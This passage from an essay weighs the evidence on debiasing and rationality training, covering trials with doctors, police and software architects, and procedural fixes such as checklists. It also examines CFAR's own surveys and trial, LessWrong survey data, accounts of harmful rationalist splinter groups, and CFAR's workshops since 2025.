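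### Sunk costs at home

There is less evidence from daily life. Richard Larrick, James Morgan and Richard Nisbett (1990) gave students a short lesson in cost-benefit reasoning, including the sunk cost rule. About a month later, they phoned the students for a seemingly unrelated survey and asked about their recent choices. Compared with untrained students, the trained students reported more choices that fitted the rule, such as giving up on something they had paid for.

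The disguise makes it less likely that students were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a lesson about walking out of bad films may make it easier for students to remember having walked out of one. The lesson could have changed students' memories as well as their behaviour, and the researchers can't separate these effects using a phone call.

### Doctors and software architects

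Lessons on bias have done less for doctors. In a controlled trial that Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues reported in 2014, senior medical students working in emergency departments learnt to recognise situations that invite certain biases, and to make themselves look for another diagnosis when they noticed one. On test cases afterwards, they made about as many mistakes as students who had not had the lesson.

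Medical knowledge may help more. In a 2020 experiment by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, some young doctors studied the findings that distinguish diseases with similar symptoms. A week later, they were less likely than other doctors to misdiagnose a case because it resembled a disease they had recently come across. Both experiments used written cases, so neither measured the effect on real patients.

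Software architects, who decide how to divide a program into parts and connect them, often become attached to their first plan. A presentation on biases failed to correct this in an early test on two groups of five students. In *Debiasing architectural decision-making*, Borowa, Jarek and colleagues (2022) replaced the presentation with an hour-long workshop that included practical exercises. They recorded 12 teams of students designing one system before the workshop and another after it. The share of biased decisions, meaning those with more biased arguments behind them than sound ones, fell from 52% to 31%. But the teams had added sound arguments without dropping the biased ones, and the researchers counted 558 signs of bias before the workshop and 552 after it.

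That study had no control group, so practice on the first design could explain some of the improvement. In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025) ran a better test. They recruited pairs who had built a system together and randomly sent one member of each pair to a workshop while the other took a break. Each person then spent up to half an hour thinking aloud about how to improve that system. The main experiment had eight pairs of students and eight pairs of professionals.

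People who had attended the workshop showed significantly less anchoring, or attachment to their first idea, and less unfounded optimism. They also showed less confirmation bias, but that difference could have been due to chance. Without training, the professionals showed more bias than the students, and they also benefited more from the workshop. This may be because they were attached to the systems they worked on for a living. If so, the result is encouraging, because it suggests that training can help people reason about things that matter to them, whereas most debiasing experiments use problems in which participants have no stake.

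The workshop taught people to list several solutions and discuss the drawbacks of each. The researchers then counted biased and unbiased statements in recordings made later that day, but this count doesn't show whether the training led to better software. Someone can mention a drawback because a teacher recommended it and still choose the design they would have chosen anyway.

### What the successful courses share

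In most of the encouraging trials, people learnt one fairly narrow skill and practised it on cases like their own. Founders tested their own businesses, and police officers discussed encounters from their time on duty. Trainees also had a cue for when to use the skill. The police course taught officers to treat their own anger or stress as a cue, although Kahneman had complained that the world provides none. The officials' cue was a summary of a trial, which looked much like the examples in their book.

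These features don't guarantee success. The medical students also learnt a specific technique for their own work, and it didn't help them. In the founders' trial, the control group worked on their own businesses too, so the difference between the groups must have come from the instruction to state and test a hypothesis, or from the feedback on how well founders did so.

Looking for what successful courses have in common is also a weak method, because unsuccessful courses may share the same features but go unpublished. A fairer test would randomly assign some officers to practise on police encounters and others to learn the same skill from everyday examples, with equal hours and equally good trainers. None of these trials made that comparison.

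These studies give some support to the content of rationality training. Rationalists teach people to separate what they saw from what they inferred, to consider other explanations, and to ask what would change their minds. Teaching versions of all three skills has changed what people do at work, or at least what they choose in a realistic exercise. The fall in arrests in Chicago is evidence that such skills are useful for more than solving puzzles.

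The evidence for general training is much weaker. A general workshop brings together people with different jobs, and its organisers hope they will recognise when to use each skill once they are home. The designers of the police course built it around situations they had already identified, and officers took it with colleagues who faced the same ones. Nobody checked whether trained officers became harder to fool about medicines or quicker to abandon a bad investment. The training that helped volunteers in the forecasting tournament and the lessons that helped pupils to judge health claims also covered the tasks that researchers later measured. Together, these trials suggest that many separate skills can be taught, but they do not show that one course can improve judgement across a person's life.

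### Changing the procedure instead of the person

An employer who worries about biased hiring can train managers to notice bias, or make them agree on how important each criterion is before they read any applications. The second approach doesn't depend on a manager remembering a lesson at the right moment.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. In 32, researchers tried to improve people's thinking through training, warnings or feedback. In 62, they changed how people encountered the decision, an approach called choice architecture, and in six they did both. Both approaches worked against every type of bias in the review. But none of the experiments compared the two approaches directly, so the review can't show which works better.

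About 35% of the experiments on changing the decision took place in real-life settings, compared with 16% of those on training, warnings and feedback. The experiments on changing the decision were also larger, with an average of about 2,250 participants compared with 230.

Unlike training, choice architecture requires someone to know which option is less biased before they can make it easier to choose. A company can enrol its staff in a pension by default because it is fairly sure that most of them will need one. Nobody could have set a sensible default for the founders in Milan, because they still had to find out whether to close each firm.

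Other procedures, which require people to know only what to check, did well in a synthesis of 38 studies by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The synthesis covers unintended bias about characteristics such as race, gender and age in decisions like hiring and medical treatment. Changing the process reduced bias more reliably than asking people to correct themselves. For example, checklists and compulsory steps reduced racial disparities in medical care, and marking guides reduced racial bias in teachers' grades. Training that only raised awareness rarely led to fairer decisions, but routines such as pausing to check the evidence sometimes did, especially when people had rehearsed them.

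These findings may not extend to reasoning errors in general. A marking guide can make teachers treat two pupils alike, but if it gives marks for the wrong things, every teacher who uses it will make the same mistake. Most of the 38 studies also measured results immediately.

Some of the changes use one bias to offset another. When an employer lists minority candidates individually and groups the others together, managers choose more minority candidates, because people tend to spread their choices across the categories they see. If the employer groups the minority candidates instead, managers choose fewer of them. Neither layout makes managers better at judging applicants, and the outcome depends on the intentions of whoever designs the form.

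Procedures can also fail when people tick every box without checking anything. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals around the world that adopted a safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes may have affected both results. The difference may also reflect how carefully teams used the checklists, since researchers helped the hospitals in the first study to introduce theirs.

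Changing the procedure seems a better first choice than training when a decision comes up often and somebody knows what usually goes wrong. A racing team that required its engineers to plot every race, including those where the engine survived, could have seen the danger of cold weather without training in confirmation bias. Training makes more sense when people can't stop to consult a form, as in most police encounters, or when nobody has foreseen the problem.

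An organisation can also use a procedure to remind people of what they have learnt. Dube and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which police supervisors asked officers to talk through how they had made decisions in recent encounters. Six weeks later, those officers were less likely to make arrests. The supervisors also encouraged officers to treat people fairly and with respect, so reflection may not fully explain the result. But regular conversations like these take little time and could provide the refresher that the Chicago officers seemed to need.

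## What the rationalist communities' own results show

Some rationalists had doubts about general training before CFAR existed. In *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence*, a 2009 post, Yudkowsky pointed to psychotherapy, where rival schools had multiplied even though experiments gave little reason to prefer one to another. He feared that schools of rationality would multiply in the same way unless someone could measure what their students learnt. A few weeks later, in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*, Alexander wrote that studying biases and probability had made his thinking clearer, but that he saw little sign of practical benefits beyond those of ordinary good sense. He suspected that weakness of will was often the bigger obstacle.

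CFAR opened three years later. Judging by its classes, it took Alexander's complaint more to heart than Yudkowsky's.

### What a workshop teaches

In *More details on CFAR’s new workshops*, Salamon (2025) lists eleven classic classes and activities that CFAR still uses. They include:

- Trigger-action plans: tie a new habit to a cue, such as taking the stairs whenever you see the lift.
- Goal factoring: list what you want from an activity, then look for a better way to get each thing.
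- Resolve cycles: set a timer for five minutes and try to solve a problem before it rings.
- Focusing: find words for a vague feeling and see what it is about.
- Inner simulator: picture your plan going wrong and notice whether you are surprised.
- Double crux: with someone who disagrees with you, look for a claim that would change both your minds.

Double crux is the closest to careful assertion, because each person has to work out what their belief depends on and say so. The inner simulator helps people find out what they actually expect, which they need to know before they can say how confident they are. Most of the other activities concern planning, motivation and emotion, and none is mainly about checking what other people tell you. Salamon seems to regard this as a gap. Her list of remaining problems, *CFAR’s todo list re: our workshops*, includes "more epistemic rationality content",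 meaning content about forming true beliefs.

So a workshop could succeed at most of what it teaches without making anyone more careful about claims.

### Before the workshop and a year later

CFAR's largest published study of its participants is *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by its researcher Dan Keys (2015). In it, 196 people filled in a survey about a week before a workshop in 2014 or 2015, and 135 of them filled it in again about a year afterwards. Their average age was 27. The table shows some of the changes, in standard deviations, with positive numbers for improvements.

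| Measure | Who devised it | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | CFAR | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | CFAR | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | CFAR | 0.36 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | CFAR | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | Psychologists | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | Psychologists | 0.19 | Yes |
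| Life satisfaction | Psychologists | 0.17 | Yes |
| Belief that people can change | Psychologists | 0.07 | No |
| Income | CFAR | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's faults and plans | CFAR | 0.02 | No |

All the gains above 0.3 came from questions that CFAR wrote. This could mean that CFAR knew better than outside psychologists what its workshops change, or that its graduates knew which answers CFAR would like. Keys raises the second possibility. The measure with the largest gain includes a question about whether people think ahead about obstacles, which the workshops tell them to do. Someone who has learnt that this is a good habit may report doing it more often even if they don't.

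The study had no control group, so Keys looked for other evidence that the workshop was responsible. Conscientiousness rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year among people in their twenties, far less than the 0.24 he found. People who answered the second survey after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six, which is evidence against a steady improvement that would have happened without the workshop.

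The surveys don't rule out the possibility that people sign up when life is going badly and then recover. Keys asked CFAR's staff whether participants tend to arrive at a low or high point in their lives, and the five who replied were split. He also notes that many people book months ahead, so some of the recovery would happen before the first survey.

A third of the participants never answered the second survey. If none of them had changed, all the effects would be 69% as large, and the effect of 0.45 would fall to 0.31. Keys thinks this is too pessimistic. For two of the workshops, CFAR kept contacting people until 88% had replied, and their average improvement was the same as in the whole sample.

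Such figures are easy to overinterpret. In *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant compared the gain of 0.36 in satisfaction with work to the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3. But the antidepressant figure is the improvement over a placebo, whereas CFAR's is the whole change over a year, whatever caused it. When a commenter pointed this out, the participant agreed and suggested comparing workshop guests with people who attend some other rationalist gathering.

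### One puzzle about Jack and Anne

Keys says that people's epistemics, or how they form beliefs, were "not a focus of this study". The survey did include four tests of reasoning. One was this puzzle:

Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne. Anne is looking at George, who is single. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

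Half the people got the puzzle before the workshop and the other half a year after, because practice might have improved their scores if they had seen it twice. In the first group, 34% were right, compared with 43% in the second. With about 60 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

According to the sample-size formula for a course trial, a study with groups of this size can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. Here, half a standard deviation would be a rise from 34% to nearly 60%. If the workshop had worked as well as the average debiasing course (0.26 standard deviations), the study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the effect.

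CFAR learned even less from the other three tests, which covered calibration, anchoring and framing (the tendency to choose differently when a question is worded differently). The participants as a group showed no clear bias on any of them, even before the workshop, so CFAR couldn't measure a reduction. The participants may have been unusually good at reasoning, or there may have been too few of them for the bias to show.

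So we can learn almost nothing from the study about whether workshops improve reasoning. People sometimes say it found no effect on bias, which is literally correct but makes it sound like evidence that there is no effect.

### The trial and the friends' reports

CFAR ran a randomised trial in 2012. It randomly decided whether some applicants could attend a workshop that summer, then surveyed both groups before the workshops and about a year later. Keys reports that those who attended gained on short measures of emotional stability and of confidence in their ability to solve problems. He warns that the trial measured many outcomes in a small sample, so these gains may be exaggerated or due to chance. A later survey without a control group also found gains on both traits (0.13 and 0.16).

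The 2012 trial also came closer than the later survey to testing how people form beliefs. Before the workshops, CFAR interviewed participants about intellectual topics and scored the quality of their reasoning. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR didn't repeat the interviews after the workshops.

When the 2015 study appeared on LessWrong, a member of the earlier trial's control group complained that CFAR had not published that trial's results, and said this made the new ones harder to trust. Keys replied that the trial had been too small to be informative, but that not writing it up had still been a mistake and he would now do so. He was right to call it a mistake, because a small trial that seems uninformative can still be pooled with later ones, but only if it is published.

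Keys was also surveying two friends of each participant before the workshop and again a year later, and expected to publish the results soon. Friends can't see everything, but they are less likely than the participants to have learnt which answers CFAR hopes for.

A few years later, a LessWrong user asked why CFAR didn't track its workshops with standard psychological tests. Keys pointed to the 2015 study and said CFAR was still collecting such data, and he was analysing a couple of years of it. But he thought the tests were mainly useful for checking that workshops had some effect, and that they gave instructors little help in deciding how to change a class. The user had also proposed Raven's matrices, a test of spotting patterns in shapes. Another reader objected that this measures a kind of intelligence that training has hardly ever improved, so even an excellent workshop probably wouldn't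 raise scores.

### Counting people who changed careers

By 2016, CFAR was judging itself mainly by its effect on the world. That year it surveyed its alumni and counted how many had an "increase in expected impact". To qualify, staff had to judge that the person was now doing high-impact work, that this work was much better than what they had been doing before, and that CFAR had played a significant part in the change. About 18% of the workshop participants surveyed met all three conditions.

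In its impact report, CFAR (2017) says that the increase was more common among people who went to alumni events or volunteered, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, or who already belonged to the effective altruism or rationalist communities. It also tended to be largest among those working for organisations in effective altruism or AI. This pattern could arise because the workshops' main benefit was introducing people to employers and friends, or because better reasoning led people to such work. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

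In *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, CFAR (2017) describes alumni in fields such as AI safety and guesses what they would have done without CFAR. Because these are selected success stories, they can show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

Like Yudkowsky's imaginary survey of lost religion, both documents count people as successes partly for agreeing with their teachers. CFAR also had a financial reason to measure agreement. *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025) reports that most of CFAR's donations up to 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. Someone who attended a workshop, reasoned carefully and decided that AI was not very dangerous would have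 added nothing to the count.

### What LessWrong's surveys can show

LessWrong's surveys reach far more people than CFAR's. Keys reports that 46% of LessWrong respondents solved the puzzle about Jack and Anne in 2012, compared with 14% in the psychology experiment it came from. The LessWrong figure is also slightly higher than the 43% of workshop graduates who solved it later, although most of the site's readers had never been to a workshop.

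CFAR put five questions about biases on the 2012 survey. It found that respondents generally showed less bias than people in published experiments, and that those more involved in the community tended to do better than newcomers, even after adjusting for measures of intelligence.

Reading LessWrong may have helped its regular readers. But people who enjoy puzzles are more likely to find the site, stay on it and fill in a long survey, and adjusting for intelligence doesn't account for differences in how much people like to think carefully. Regular readers had also had more chances to come across posts about the biases being tested.

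One of Keys's comparisons suggests that CFAR workshops attracted people who already believed that people can change. On LessWrong's 2013 survey, workshop alumni held this belief more strongly than other readers (d = 0.21). But participants in the 2015 study scored higher before their workshop than the alumni had on the LessWrong survey (3.04 against 2.86 on a four-point scale), and their scores hardly changed afterwards. The study was too small to exclude a modest effect from the workshop.

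The surveys are also a poor test of calibration. The 2012 survey asked people when Thomas Bayes was born and how confident they were that their answer was within 20 years of the correct date. If many confident people got this wrong, they might be overconfident in general, or the question might be misleading. As in scored practice, each person would need to answer dozens of questions before anyone could tell which.

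### Groups that went badly wrong

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), describes perhaps half a dozen small groups that grew out of the communities and came to hold very strange beliefs. Brennan, who is a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups.

The best known are the Zizians, a loose group that Brennan reports is linked to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, some teams came to believe in demons and fought one another with occult rituals. A third group, Black Lotus, formed around a camp at the Burning Man festival, and its leader had a lot of control over members.

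Most of Brennan's interviewees thought that people in such groups had acted on ideas they sincerely held, and that isolation had made things worse. Outsiders often assume instead that the groups control members through threats and lack of sleep, and that the beliefs are an excuse. The Zizians, for example, had argued for years for an obscure version of decision theory that says one should always escalate when threatened. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously by working out what a belief implies and acting on it, which makes a mistaken belief far more dangerous.

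People who had learnt to question authority could still end up obeying a leader, because someone who distrusts experts and can't work everything out alone has to rely on somebody else. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Group members were sceptical of outsiders' claims but believed one another too readily.

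Isolation then removed the usual checks. Brennan points out that if someone meets four people who believe a piece of nonsense and no one who doubts it, everyone will seem to agree. The listener is counting one source several times, a mistake that is harder to avoid when they live with all the sources.

To practise the two habits, Brennan advises individuals to check the argument, or ask a friend they didn't meet through the group, before believing something because everyone around them does. Brennan also advises trusting a conclusion less if the reasoning behind it is long and abstract, especially if it says that hurting someone is acceptable. A long argument can be unreliable even when each step is probably right. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that they all hold is about 35%.

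Brennan also found that groups tended to stay healthy when they worked on something that could visibly fail. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, learnt to program and drive, and played calibration games. The troubled groups spent many hours discussing their members' psychology, where nobody could show that a theory was wrong. Brennan treats CFAR as a partial exception, because it also worked on psychology but mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

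One of the people Brennan interviewed said that abuse and even murder occur in every community, and that rationalists merely have more interesting reasons for them. Nobody has counted such groups among, say, equally young and idealistic people in the same city, so it is hard to know whether they are more common among rationalists. If they are, the kind of people who join could also be a reason. Brennan thinks the promise to teach people to think better especially attracts people with serious problems in their lives, and has suggested elsewhere that people become rationalists because they distrust authority and like secret knowledge, not because they are unusually good at thinking.

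Salamon accepts some responsibility. In her list of problems, she writes that guests who practise deferring to instructors "about what weird things to do with their minds" may later defer to the leader of a cult. If so, the old workshops taught some people to trust received claims rather than question them, whatever the instructors said in class. She also now thinks the instructors claimed more authority than they deserved.

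### The workshops since 2025

CFAR's new workshops are partly an attempt to correct this. *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* says the first one "went quite well". A second followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and in June CFAR announced a third for the autumn. About two-thirds of the material is classic CFAR content, and much of the rest is about treating people, oneself included, as more than a set of beliefs and goals. In one new class, participants notice when they have judged someone by answering an easier question than the one they meant to ask, then check their judgement by talking to the person.

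Instructors now tell guests to keep a technique only if they can see that it helps them. This is sound advice for a technique for getting to the gym, but it works less well for reasoning, because people who have become overconfident will usually feel that their thinking has improved.

Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, replied to Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending the new workshops. He said that some staff had at times put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, though he thought more than 95% of participants had had no such problem. Salamon denied this, saying that she and her colleagues had always felt a duty of care and that she had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety work.

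Sabien said he was not free to give details, and asked readers to weigh his warning by how far they trusted him. One reader objected that nobody can answer an accusation without specifics. Both had a point, since silence would have kept a relevant opinion from people, one held by someone who had worked there for years, but readers who didn't know Sabien had little basis for judging it.

Other commenters asked about mental illness. Salamon knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 people who had attended CFAR's longer events. She also knew of one among people who had been accepted but had not yet attended. She didn't say how many people were in the second group, so the rates can't be compared, and she may not have heard of every case. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or to consult a psychiatrist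 first. A critic replied that training in how to tell what is real ought to make psychosis less likely.

Salamon no longer describes the workshops mainly as training. When a reader of *More details on CFAR’s new workshops* asked why CFAR had not tried weekly courses or clearly measurable experiments, she answered that it aimed to create a social setting in which people think well together, and that this described its work better than "individual rationality training". She also says CFAR can't yet explain how the workshops change people, or say whether the rationality exercises cause the changes.

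Shorter courses can work for some people. Around 2020, a student organiser in Cambridge turned CFAR material into four 90-minute classes and asked participants two or three months later whether the lessons had had a lasting effect. The organiser judged that the lessons had helped greatly in 5 of 35 cases, helped somewhat in 12 and made no real difference in 18. The class on disagreement, which taught people to find their cruxes and to restate the other person's view, did best, with four successes among six participants. The numbers are very small, and the organiser was assessing their own classes.

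CFAR still collects opinions more than test results. It surveys guests as they leave, and in November their favourite activity was taking turns in pairs to help each other with a problem of their choice. The participant who wrote about the Austin workshop saved at least 20 hours of research work by talking to instructors there, but acknowledged that this benefit came from good advice. Salamon says that randomised trials haven't verified most of what CFAR teaches, and when she announced the new workshops, she asked readers what data CFAR should collect.

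The participant suggested comparing workshop guests with people at another gathering. This would be a good start, especially if people were assigned to one or the other at random. If the workshop had the average effect of a debiasing course, and everyone took a reasoning test before and after, CFAR would need about 120 people in each group, so it would have to run five workshops of 25 guests each.
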